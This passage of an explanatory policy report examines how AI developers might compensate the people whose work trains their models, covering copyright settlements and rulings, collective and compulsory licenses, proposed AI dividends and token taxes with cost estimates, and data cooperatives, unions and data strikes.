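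Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, and rejected arguments that it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The first payments, due in the week of November 23, were $2,203.56 a work, about 70% of the total. The rest depends on a final deposit that Anthropic must make within 30 days of its stock market launch, which took place in mid-November, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Payments for works still in dispute will come later. Two law firms left out of the fee award have appealed, which concerns the lawyers' money more than the authors'.

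### Whether training needs a license

Alsup's view of training is one judge's opinion, and the value of every license depends on whether other courts agree. Under American law, people may copy a copyrighted work without permission if the copying is "fair use". To decide, judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the copier took and the effect on the market for the original.

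Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the 13 authors suing had offered too little evidence of harm. But he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases. Large numbers of machine-written romance novels, for example, could hurt romance writers' sales even if no book copied another. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both judges tied their decisions to the facts of their cases. The US Copyright Office had concluded in May 2025 that some training would be fair use and some would not.

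The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer, a startup called ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had trained a research tool for lawyers on headnotes from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are short summaries, written by Westlaw's editors, of the points of law in a court decision. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that ROSS had no fair use defense because it was building a competitor to Westlaw. ROSS had closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

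The decision may not help novelists much. ROSS's tool found existing court opinions and didn't write anything, and the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Headnotes are less creative than novels, which made ROSS's defense easier, but its product competed with the original much more directly than a chatbot competes with any one book. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, predicts that the reasoning will spread, though other courts are free to reject it. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts had not settled the question as of early November.

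Judges also disagree about whether lost license fees count as harm. The trial judge in the ROSS case found that ROSS had damaged a market for legal AI training data, as the law professor Matthew Sag notes (Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). Alsup and Chhabria rejected this reasoning as circular, because a writer loses a fee only if she had the right to charge one, and the court is trying to decide whether she had that right. But as licensing grows and dozens of publishers sell training rights, it becomes harder to argue that the market doesn't exist.

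For now, developers buy licenses partly as insurance. If a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a court will make it pay $3,000 for each book it trained on, avoiding that risk is worth $1,200 a book, plus legal costs. HarperCollins got $5,000 a book, so its buyer must also have wanted something else, such as clean files or a good relationship with a publisher. If the Supreme Court declared all training fair use, developers would no longer need this insurance, and people whose work is already on the open web would have little left to sell.

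A ruling the other way would help owners who can afford to use it. The nurse has owned the copyright in her blog post since she wrote it, but she never registered it, so she can't claim the fixed awards that gave Bartz's lawyers leverage. Proving what she lost would cost far more than the post is worth.

### Collective and compulsory licenses

In a collective license, an organization sells permission on behalf of many owners and divides the fee among them. Songwriters have licensed their work this way for more than a century. A radio station pays a society such as ASCAP for the right to play any song in the society's catalog, and the society pays members according to how often stations play their songs. In the Nordic countries, the law lets some of these societies license the work of people who never joined, unless those people opt out.

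A compulsory license removes the owner's right to refuse. Since 1909, American musicians have been able to record their own version of a published song without permission if they pay a rate set by the government. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan propose something similar for AI training, with courts setting a fee instead of requiring permission.

Unjust enrichment law leaves open whether to imagine a writer bargaining alone or together with all other writers. Collective and compulsory licenses both address this problem. Under a collective license, writers bargain together. Under a compulsory license, an official or tribunal sets the price, and owners cannot hold out for more. A writer who objects to AI on principle would much prefer a collective license, provided that she can stay out of it.

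In a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson examines whether collective licensing is feasible for AI training. This is harder than licensing music. A radio station can list the songs it played, but attribution methods are too unreliable to list the works a chatbot drew on. People who post gardening advice also don't belong to collecting societies, as songwriters do.

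The payment per work also depends on how many works share the money. If a collecting society received $100 million a year from developers and spent 10% of it on administration, it could pay $45 each for 2 million books, but only 9 cents each for a billion web posts. So a collective license could plausibly work for books, recorded music and news, where owners are known and already organized, but not for ordinary web posts.

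In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory license that would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to. Once a model made money, its developer would pay royalties at a rate set by a government-appointed body, and a single organization would collect and distribute them. Small developers wouldn't have to negotiate with thousands of owners, but authors couldn't refuse to let their work be used.

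The European Parliament called for creators to be paid and to be able to opt out of training in a resolution of March 10, 2026, which Luo and colleagues cite. The resolution isn't binding. European law already lets developers copy openly available works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights, so creators can refuse but have no general right to a fee if they don't.

### When payment speeds up replacement

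Supporters of licenses often argue that payment will protect creative work. The most direct challenge to that claim is a model by Luo, Manzoor, Yang and Yao, in which paying two creators leaves one of them with no customers. In the model, a platform sells pictures by a stronger and a weaker creator at the same price, and AI pictures at another.

The paper includes an example, scaled up here to 1,000 customers and prices in dollars. A picture by the stronger creator is worth up to $70 to a customer, and one by the weaker creator up to $40. A picture is worth less to customers whose tastes are further from the creator's style. An AI picture is worth $55 to everyone, because its quality is the average of the two creators' and customers can describe exactly what they want.

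Creators keep 30% of their own sales. Taking part costs the weaker creator $516 and the stronger one $902, for things like equipment and upkeep of a portfolio. With payment for training data, they also split 30% of the revenue from AI pictures equally. The platform chooses the prices that earn it the most:

| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
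| Price of an AI picture | | $55 | $55 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the AI | | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Stronger creator's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |
| Platform's income | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |

In the middle column, the weaker creator just breaks even. At $36.10 she would have 39 customers and earn $422, less than the $516 it costs her to take part, so the platform stops at $35.10 to keep her data.

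In the last column, her share of AI revenue is nearly 15 times her cost of staying, so the platform can raise the price of creators' pictures to $62.50. At that price, nobody buys her work, and only the 75 people whose taste is closest to the stronger creator's buy his.

She could still refuse to let the AI train on her pictures, because creators can opt out in this version of the model. But refusing wouldn't help her, because at $62.50 she would have no customers anyway, and she would lose her share of the AI money.

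Better AI increases the difference between what creators earn with the payment rule and without it. If an AI picture were worth $70, the platform would sell everyone AI pictures under the rule, and each creator would earn $10,500 without selling anything. Without the rule, creators' prices and sales would stay the same, because the platform would still need to keep the weaker creator in business.

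Customers pay for most of this. In the middle column, the pictures they buy are worth $6,209 more to them than they paid, and in the last column only $281 more. The platform also earns less, so it wouldn't choose to pay creators here. If taking part cost creators twice as much, though, the platform would earn only $35,338 without paying them, and it would pay them voluntarily. A company that sets up a contributor fund may therefore be looking for a cheaper way to keep its supply of data.

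Even small payments can have this effect. If all 1,000 customers bought AI pictures at $55, a fund with 3.3% of the revenue, split evenly, would cover both creators' costs. The platform would no longer need to protect their sales, and the creators would make almost no profit.

The weaker creator's threat to leave matters only if her license can expire or customers want new pictures. If the platform can use her old photographs forever, she would probably lose her customers whether or not it paid her, but payment would at least give her an income.

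The model also assumes that there are only two creators and that the AI needs both of them. A real stock photo site has a vast number of photographers, and losing one would barely affect it, so it might let her sales disappear without paying her for her data. Photographers who could threaten to leave together would be more like the creators in the model.

The platform also sets a single price for both creators' work. If the weaker creator could set her own price, she could go back to $27.50 and win back some customers. The model is of little use for understanding OpenAI and a novelist, partly because OpenAI doesn't decide what bookshops charge for her novel.

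Luo and colleagues test some of their other assumptions. If creators receive AI revenue in proportion to the quality of their work, the weaker creator's share falls by about $2,081 and the stronger one's rises by the same amount, but prices and sales don't change. She regains customers only if getting the AI to produce the right picture takes effort worth more than about $36 in this example. That may be true for a client who needs a photograph of a real event, but it probably isn't for one who needs a generic picture of an office.

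In this model, payment therefore protects creators' incomes but not the demand for their work. The model leaves out whether creators who live on AI revenue would keep making new work. A fund that pays only for new pictures might keep them working, but on photographs used only to train AI.

A photographers' association that wants its members to keep selling pictures to people would need to bargain over the pictures' price and search ranking as well as the size of the fund. Book authors face less of this risk because the company paying for their data doesn't usually run the store that sells their books.

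## Data dividends and AI levies

Licenses and court settlements pay people who can prove they own something that a company wants or has already taken. People who wrote an old blog post or answered questions on a gardening forum rarely qualify. A data dividend would include them because it would go to the whole public.

To pay one, a government first has to choose a tax base, which is the thing it charges for, such as words generated, profits or company shares. It also needs a rate, an agency to collect the money and a list of people to pay. If everyone gets the same amount, the formula is:

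payment = (rate × base − running costs) / number of people

A 2% charge on $5 billion of profits raises $100 million. If the scheme costs $1 million to run and 10 million people share the rest, each gets $9.90.

In 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a "data dividend" that would let Californians share in the wealth companies make from their data. He didn't name a base or a rate, so nobody could calculate what a Californian would receive, and the idea stalled.

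### A tenth of a cent per word

*The AI Dividend*, a 2023 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, proposes that large technology companies pay $0.001 for every word their AI models generate in the United States, with similar fees for images. The Commerce Department would collect the money and split it equally. Schneier and Raghavan expected each person to get a couple hundred dollars a year.

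Raghavan and Schneier (2023) set out the details in a policy outline with the same title. American companies with revenue of $10 million a year or less would pay nothing, but foreign companies would pay whatever their size, so that a large company couldn't avoid the fee by moving abroad. Companies would owe the fee even on answers they give away. The department would pay out the whole fund every quarter, minus running costs of at most 1%. In the essay, every resident would get a share, but the outline includes only adults.

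These proposals are modeled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which has sent residents a share of the state's oil money for four decades. Alaska has to save because its oil will run out, so it invests the money and pays the dividend from the earnings. The AI Dividend would spend everything it collected, which is less of a problem because a developer can train on the same text again next year.

The bigger difference is that Alaska owns the oil under state land, so its residents resemble shareholders receiving a dividend. The federal government doesn't own the nurse's blog post or the millions of posts that people wrote in other countries.

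### What the fee would raise today

The estimate of a couple hundred dollars was about the right size for its time. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day, as quoted in Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think*. At a tenth of a cent each, those words would have raised $36.5 billion a year. If all the words had gone to American users, each of the roughly 340 million US residents would have received about $107, and other companies' output would have added to that.

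AI models now write far more. In May 2026 Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second, a total that very likely includes both what its models read and what they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes eight tokens of input for each token of output, which means that Google's models write about 130 million tokens a second. The dividend follows in four steps:

1. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the models write about 4.1 quadrillion tokens a year.
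2. A word is about 1.33 tokens, by the conversion that Thompson (2026) uses in his estimates of AI output. That makes 3.1 quadrillion words.
3. At $0.001 a word, the fee comes to $3.1 trillion.
4. The fee covers only use in the United States. If that is a quarter of the total, which is a guess, the fund gets $770 billion. Each resident receives about $2,270, or each adult about $2,850.

The answer depends heavily on how much of the traffic is output. Thompson assumes a quarter when a company reports only a total. The share is much lower for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and send the same files back to the model at each one. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), based on a service through which developers use many companies' models, found that 99% of agents' tokens in October were input. The same calculation with each assumption gives:

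| Share of Google's tokens that are output | Words a year, worldwide | Fee on a quarter of them | Each US resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (like agents on OpenRouter) | 0.28 quadrillion | $71 billion | $210 |
| 11% (Epoch AI) | 3.1 quadrillion | $770 billion | $2,270 |
| 25% (Thompson) | 7.1 quadrillion | $1.8 trillion | $5,230 |

Google's traffic has probably grown since May. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that its models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its interface for other software (O'Shei, 2026, *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*). That is twice the April figure.

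### Why nobody would pay it

Companies wouldn't pay these amounts, because the fee is many times the price of the words. In October, the average agent request on OpenRouter used 86,200 tokens, which would cost about one cent at November's average agent price of 12 cents per million tokens. About 860 of those tokens, or 650 words, are output, so the fee would be 65 cents.

One of Schneier's readers calculated in 2023 that the fee would make a popular OpenAI model about 350 times as expensive. Raghavan and Schneier argue that even a fee of 100 times the cost of generating text would be affordable for most uses, because people charge so much more to write. They are right about a shop that would pay 30 cents for a 300-word product description. But Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees were each using about a million output tokens a day, which would incur a fee of about $750 per employee per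 day. Meta would cut back long before paying that, so actual dividends would be far below $2,270.

A levy set as a percentage of the price would be easier to collect. A quarter of Google's traffic is about 9.5 quadrillion tokens a year, which would be worth $3.9 billion at the 41 cents per million that OpenRouter's non-agent users paid in November. A 10% levy would raise $388 million, or $1.14 per resident. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all companies' traffic is about four times Google's, so charging every company would bring the dividend to just under $5. These figures are rough because OpenRouter's customers favor cheap models and Google's search summaries have no price.

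Falling prices are another reason to prefer a percentage charge to a fixed fee per word. Between early January and late November, the average price of a token on OpenRouter fell by 84%, while customers' spending rose more than eightfold. A fixed fee per word would have risen about sixfold relative to the price. A 10% charge would have stayed the same share of the price and raised more than eight times as much money, though from a very small starting sum.

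### Paying by rank

HitRecord, an online platform where people make films, music and art together, proposes unequal payments. *If AI businesses use your content or data* would restrict developers to training on the work of people who opted in, and those people could set limits on how it was used. Each time the model produced an answer, the developer would calculate the revenue from that answer and put a portion into a payment pool. HitRecord suggests half as a benchmark because YouTube shares about half its advertising revenue with video creators. A ranking of how much each contributor's work mattered to the answer would determine their share of the pool.

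If an answer about tomato blight earns a developer one cent and the gardener's old posts account for a tenth of the answer, half a cent goes into the pool and the gardener gets a twentieth of a cent. A thousand such answers would earn him 50 cents. Under the AI Dividend, the developer would owe 20 cents for a single 200-word answer, and the gardener would share that money with everyone else in the country.

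YouTube can divide its revenue because it knows which video a viewer watched. HitRecord accepts that AI developers can't yet trace an answer to its training data in the same way, and attribution methods remain too unreliable to decide anyone's pay. Free answers also bring in no money directly, so there is nothing to share unless the developer spreads subscription or advertising income over all its answers.

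Rankings give people a reason to keep making useful work, and HitRecord rejects equal shares partly because each would be tiny. But unequal shares of a small pool also leave most people with almost nothing, and mainly help the few contributors whose work the model uses often.

### How the tax base changes what companies do

Companies change their behavior to reduce their taxes, so two taxes that raise the same amount can affect contributors differently. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on the profits of AI products may do little to change how companies get their data. Exemptions for companies that pay creators would influence this more directly.

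A developer with $10 billion in profits would owe $200 million under a 2% profits tax. If it paid $50 million to license books it could otherwise copy for free, its profits would fall by $50 million but its tax by only $1 million, so the tax gives it almost no new reason to pay for the license. If the government also subtracted every dollar paid to creators from the tax bill, the license would cost the developer nothing extra.

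The public pays for that incentive, because the fund loses the $50 million that the authors gain. Faivre and Cen observe that a credit for the amount paid encourages big licensing deals, while a credit for the number of creators paid encourages many small payments. A developer could claim the whole of the first credit by paying one large publisher, and could qualify for the second by sending a cent each to 10 million people. Most licensing money now stops with go-betweens, so a credit meant for contributors would have to count only the money that reaches them.

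Faivre and Cen also suggest taxing developers on the number of training examples produced by people rather than AI models. Counting examples is easier than tracing their effect. But a developer could then lower its tax by replacing human writing with AI-generated text, which is at odds with the tax's aim of helping writers.

The AI Dividend gives developers little reason to pay creators. The fee is the same whether public data makes up all of a model's training material or a tiny fraction. A model is exempt only if it is trained entirely on private data whose creators agreed to AI use when they made it. The licenses for which HarperCollins received $5,000 a book would not reduce the buyer's fee, since the authors agreed long after writing. The fee would mainly encourage shorter answers, because a developer could halve its bill by training its models to give answers half as long.

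### Wealth funds and token taxes

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan in June 2026. Under his bill, the largest AI companies would pay a single tax of half their stock, and the shares would go into a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and start with an annual dividend of 5%, or about $1,000 a person, McNeal reports in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026). It would also pay for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

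Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. Paying $1,000 to each of 340 million people would use $340 billion of that, leaving only $10 billion of the first payout for housing. The payment also depends on stock prices, so if AI shares lost half their value, the same 5% would come to about $500 per person.

Sanders cites the Alaska and Norway funds as precedents for his own. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, calls the comparison "a square peg" because Silicon Valley companies are so unlike the industries behind those funds. Alaska and Norway invested their oil money across many industries, so their payments no longer depend on oil alone, while Sanders's fund would begin with shares in a single industry. But an independent commission would manage his fund and could block company decisions that hurt the public, so people would gain some say as well as money.

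Other American proposals tax different things and spend the money in different ways:

| Proposal | What companies would pay | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology firms | Workers, infrastructure and environmental repair |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's AI tax | A tax that takes account of data centers' energy use | Not specified by Faivre and Cen |
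| House bill of September 2026 | A tax on AI tokens | Housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care |

The token tax in Osmonbekov (2026), which Fortune covered in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, is meant to create jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. It would therefore help someone who lost work to AI even if no developer had copied her writing. Altman has proposed an American Equity Fund, which would give the public a share of the gains from owning AI companies, and OpenAI revived the idea in a recent policy paper.

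### Contributors outside the country

Much of the text used to train American AI models comes from abroad. *The AI Dividend*, a short blog reply to Schneier and Raghavan's piece of the same name, objects that AI tools infringe the rights of people everywhere and argues that companies should pay when they scrape data rather than when customers use the model. Several of Schneier's readers made the same complaint.

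Raghavan and Schneier answer that American data is the most valuable for models used in the United States, and that other countries can charge their own fees. This makes legal sense, since Congress can't easily run a payment system for other countries. But it sends the money to places where people use AI, whether or not the data came from there. If Kenyans generate a twentieth as many words with AI per person as Americans, then at the same rate a Kenyan would get $10 when an American gets $200, even if they had contributed equally. An Indian programmer whose forum answers help developers in Texas would get nothing for that use. A treaty could set aside part of each country's fees for contributors elsewhere, though governments would need to agree on how to divide it.

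### Equal shares and small checks

Equal shares also ignore differences between contributors inside the country. Schneier and Raghavan defend them, arguing that tracing contributions would be difficult and invasive, and that paying by the word would encourage people to produce "endless drivel". For common material, equal shares are close to what the Shapley value would give. But they give the botanist with the only records of certain alpine plants much less than the Shapley value would, and no more than a resident who has never written anything online.

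When a payment is only a few dollars, those errors matter less than the cost of correcting them. If the dividend is $1.14 a year, the 1% limit on running costs leaves the Commerce Department about one cent per person to make four payments, but mailing a single check costs much more. A fund that small would do more good as a grant to libraries or forums, or as part of the public spending in the token tax bill. A dividend is worth sending only if the charge is large enough to affect how people use AI, or if the public owns a large stake in the companies.

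### A license nobody signed

Schneier and Raghavan object that companies take people's work "without our knowledge and consent", but their plan wouldn't require consent either. A company that agreed to pay into their proposed fund would get a compulsory license to train on public data, and people couldn't withdraw their posts or refuse on principle.

How much she loses depends on copyright law, which the plan leaves in place. If courts decide that training is fair use, she loses no right to refuse, because companies could already train on her work without permission. If courts decide the opposite, a license that covered her work would take away a right she had just won, and one that didn't would be of little use to companies, which would still have to negotiate with her. A better version would cover only material whose owners hadn't opted out or signed their own license, although most people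 would never learn that they had the choice.

### Whether a dividend pays a debt

Supporters often describe these payments as money people are owed. Schneier and Raghavan tell readers, "You are owed profits for your data". Sanders said the time had come "to reclaim what was stolen from us", and Hale (2026) used the line as a headline.

A company's debt should depend on what it took and from whom. A large developer that licensed every work in its training data and paid all its data workers well would owe contributors nothing more. But the published descriptions of the Sanders bill contain no exemption for such a company, and the AI Dividend would exempt it only if the creators had agreed when they made the work. A retired man in Ohio who has never been online would get a full share under either plan, though no company took anything from him. Raghavan and Schneier set their fee to give people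 a "meaningful but modest" amount, without estimating what the data was worth.

If AI companies passed the whole fee on to customers, Americans who use AI heavily would pay higher prices and those who don't would come out ahead. A customer whose use generated $500 in fees would get a $200 dividend and be $300 worse off, while the man in Ohio would gain $200. The companies would lose some sales but pay contributors nothing out of their own profits. A tax on stock is harder to pass on, so Sanders's plan would take more from the owners.

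These features make both plans mainly redistribution. They can be seen as payment for data only if data is treated as common property, as Leo XIV treats it, so that companies owe rent to the public as a whole. Even then, the owners would include people in Lima and Nairobi, and a fund for Americans alone would pay only some of those owners.

A developer that paid into a public fund would still owe an illustrator for work it had no right to copy and an annotator for hours it underpaid, just as a company that pays income tax also owes its employees their wages. Redistribution can still be a good policy, and people whose jobs AI replaces may need it more than most contributors do.

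## Data cooperatives and data unions

A public dividend pays people but gives them no say over their data. Data cooperatives and data unions would let people decide together whether to sell their data and at what price. The economic argument for these groups is that someone who sells her data alone will get very little for it, even if she cares a lot about her privacy.

### Why selling alone pays so little

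Data about one person often reveals something about others. When someone uploads her DNA to a genealogy site, she also reveals genetic information about relatives who never agreed to it, as *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can lower the price of data.

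Suppose a company wants the health and shopping records of two sisters, Ana and Beth. Each would lose $10 if the company knew everything about her. But the sisters are so alike that either one's records reveal 80% of what the company wants to know about the other.

If Ana sells her records, Beth loses $8 of privacy whether or not she sells her own. Beth loses only another $2 by selling, so she will accept $2. Ana is in the same position if Beth sells. The company gets both sets of records for $4 and does $20 of harm.

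Each sister would want $10 if she thought the other would refuse, so the company could promise each of them $10.01 if her sister refuses and $2.01 if her sister sells. Either way, each is a cent better off selling, so both sell. The company pays $4.02, less than half of what one sister's records would have cost on their own. In their own two-person example, Acemoglu and colleagues also find that buying from both people is cheaper than buying from one once the correlation between them passes about 0.85.

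The general rule is that a person's price covers only the extra information that her own data reveals:

price = value of her privacy × (share revealed if she sells − share revealed if she doesn't)

For Ana, that is $10 × (1 − 0.8) = $2. The sisters each value their privacy at $10 and still sell their data for $2, so people's willingness to give away data doesn't necessarily mean they place little value on privacy, though economists have often read it that way.

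The sale can also do more harm than good. If full information about each sister is worth $7 to the company, it gains $14 and pays about $4, while the sisters end up $16 worse off between them. Acemoglu and colleagues find that in some conditions people would be better off overall if nobody could sell data, and that competition between platforms doesn't fix the problem. In their example with two communities of ten people, even weak links between the communities made the market harmful when one community cared enough about privacy.

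Suppose the sisters decide together. Selling both sets of records does $20 of harm, so they ask for at least $20. A company that values the information at $14 doesn't buy it, and nobody loses anything. If the company values it at $30, the two sides might settle on $25, which leaves each sister $2.50 better off.

The agreement works only if both sisters keep it. Suppose they turn down the company that values their data at $14, and it then offers Beth $10.01 for hers alone. She gains a cent by accepting. The company learns all of Beth's information and 80% of Ana's, which is worth $12.60 to it, and Ana loses $8 without being asked.

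This argument applies to chatbot conversations, medical records and phone activity, but not to the nurse's old blog post on burns, which reveals no one's private information. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) offer a different reason for the low price of published work. Copying information costs almost nothing, so when many people sell similar information, competition pushes its price toward zero. They also conclude that contributors need to bargain as a group.

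Acemoglu and colleagues propose another remedy, an intermediary that removes from each person's data whatever describes other people. If Ana sold her data, Beth would keep her privacy and could still ask for $10. The idea looks better suited to targeted advertising than to AI training, because a model learns mostly from patterns that many people share, and the filter would remove many of those patterns.

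### Who decides and who gets paid

Reformers have proposed several kinds of group:

| Design | Who runs it | How it decides | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | Members, who own it | Members vote or elect a board | Control, services or a share of any surplus |
| Data union | Members or their negotiators | Negotiators make deals with outside companies | Money, privacy terms or the right to move their data |
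| Data trust | Trustees with a legal duty to the people whose data they hold | Trustees follow the trust's written purposes | Whatever the trust document promises |
| Mediator of individual data | An organization that represents many people | It bargains on their behalf | Royalties or wages |

*Data Cooperatives* (2025) distinguishes unions from cooperatives by what they mainly do. A union tries to get the best terms from an outside company, while a cooperative governs how its members' data is used. Many groups would do some of both. The term "mediator of individual data" comes from Lanier and Weyl's *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, in Harvard Business Review, and follows from their view of data as labor.

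A trust suits people who don't want to go to meetings, but they have to rely on the trustees. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* describes a fictional future in which members keep more power. "Data coalitions" bargain for millions of people, who vote directly or through delegates and can switch coalitions, though switching can mean losing access to some online services.

None of these designs sets how much each member receives. Suppose a cooperative of 1,000 patients sells a dataset for $100,000 and spends $20,000 on running costs. Equal shares would be $80 each. But the buyer may have mainly wanted the records of 50 members with a rare disease. If those 50 got half the money, they would receive $800 each and everyone else about $42. The other 950 could outvote them, but the 50 could then leave with the most valuable records, so a sensible majority would offer them more than an equal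 share.

### What the law allows

The European Union provided for data cooperatives in its Data Governance Act, adopted in 2022. According to *The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing*, the original proposal had cooperatives helping people to "negotiate terms and conditions for data processing before they consent". The final act kept that role, but people can't sign away their rights under EU data protection law, so each member still consents for herself. This protects a member who disagrees with a deal, but it also means a cooperative can't stop members from selling their data on their own. The act doesn't require companies to negotiate with anyone.

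Competition law is a bigger obstacle. People who agree on a price for their data risk being treated as a cartel, as self-employed workers do, because the exemption for employee unions generally doesn't cover them. A cooperative that sells one pooled dataset probably faces less legal risk than a union that tells its members what to charge, because no member could have sold the pool alone.

Other sellers have won exceptions to antitrust law. American farmers, for example, have been able to market their crops through cooperatives since 1922. Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities to create a "safe harbor" for groups that bargain over data, a published rule on what they may do without being sued. They add that US states could help, because federal antitrust law doesn't apply to a state's own policies. The Supreme Court established that principle in 1943, in a case about a California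 program that propped up raisin prices.

One argument against an exemption is that a data union could charge every developer $20 million, which would barely affect the largest AI companies but would shut out a university laboratory. Vincent and colleagues expect collective bargaining to spread power more widely, but a high flat fee could concentrate it. A fee based on the developer's revenue would avoid this.

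### What existing groups have achieved

MIDATA, a Swiss health cooperative, lets people store their medical data on an encrypted platform and choose which studies may use it. Members govern it at a general assembly and elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests. The cooperative deliberately does not pay them. MIDATA's *My Data* compares the model to blood donation and says the cooperative reinvests any profit in its services. MIDATA is a good example of shared control, but it offers little evidence of what data would earn.

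Driver's Seat, an American cooperative for people who drive for companies like Uber and Lyft, planned to pay its members any profit as dividends, according to DRK Foundation, which backs social enterprises. Drivers recorded their trips and earnings in an app, and the cooperative sold analysis of this data to city planners and public agencies. Members also learned from each other's data which hours and companies paid best, according to Mozilla Foundation's *gig workers find solidarity through data*.

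That information may have been worth more to drivers than any dividend. A driver who works 30 hours a week and uses it to earn an extra $1 an hour gains $1,560 a year. If the cooperative sold a city a report based on 1,000 drivers' data for $100,000, each driver would get $100 at most.

Driver's Seat still struggled. Its entry in the Platform Co-op Directory, last updated in March 2024, lists ten members, trouble finding funding, and a development stage of "reflection and introspection". A Princeton thesis, *Designing for Efficiency* (2025), found that the app had received no regular updates since its 2019 launch, though some drivers were still using it.

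Karya, a nonprofit based in Bengaluru, pays rural Indians to produce data such as recordings of their own languages. Its workers don't own it, but Time magazine reported in 2023 that it passed on the proceeds when it resold their data. It also paid them at least $5 an hour, far above India's minimum wage. By then it had paid about $800,000 to 30,000 people, or roughly $27 each. That is little more than five hours' work at that rate, so the work did not yet provide a steady income.

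Several newer groups deal with data for AI. Vana, a startup that grew out of MIT, asks people to pool their data and decide together which companies can train on it. The First International Data Union formed in 2025 to give members control over what they tell chatbots. Mozilla Data Collective, launched in November 2025, is a marketplace where communities set the terms for using their datasets. It is a company with a protected social mission, not a cooperative. According to the Mozilla Foundation's press release, more than 190 organizations share over 600 datasets there, with up to $10 million in support from the foundation. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) presents the marketplace as an alternative to mass scraping.

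Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call collective bargaining by data unions "nascent". Kazlauskas co-founded Vana, so she has every reason to be optimistic about them.

Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) describes a service through which people sell their data individually. Users install a tracker on their phones, choose what it records, and set their own prices. Earlier attempts to pay consumers directly for data struggled. One possible reason, based on Acemoglu and colleagues' argument, is that a buyer that already has the shopping habits of 100,000 similar people has little need to meet the next person's price.

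Nesta, a British innovation foundation, is more hopeful. It estimates that advertisers spend about £1,000 a year online per UK household, which households pay back through higher prices. It wants data unions to capture some of that money for their members. But advertisers are paying for people's attention and the platforms' services as well as data. A union that won a tenth of the money would bring in £100 a year per household, before its own costs.

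### What a data strike can do

A data union can threaten to withhold its members' data. *Data Leverage* (2020) calls this a data strike, and counts deleting data, leaving a service, or continuing to use it with tools that block tracking as ways to strike.

Most strikes would need enormous numbers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that a language model's performance typically rises with the amount of training data raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.5. If strikers' data is no better or worse than everyone else's, the loss would be:

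| Data withheld | Performance lost (power of 0.3) | Performance lost (power of 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 29.3% |

With a billion equal contributors, 100 million would have to strike to make the model 3% to 5% worse. These figures are rough because the relationship between data and performance may not hold at the scale of the largest models, and a developer could offset some of the loss by spending more on computing.

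*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without real websites that had opted out of crawling by January 2025. Leaving those sites out had an even smaller effect on the models' general knowledge, almost none, but performance in biomedicine fell when the training data excluded major publishers. The models had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might have learned more from the missing sites.

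So the effect of a data strike depends heavily on whose data is removed. Strikers could target one narrow ability, such as a film site's recommendations for a single genre, or recruit the heaviest users, whose data has an outsized effect. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies the extreme case, in which people choose their deletion requests to do the most damage to a model. That is the most a perfectly informed union could achieve. A real union would have trouble finding the records whose removal would do the most damage, since methods for tracing a model's behavior to its training data are still unreliable.

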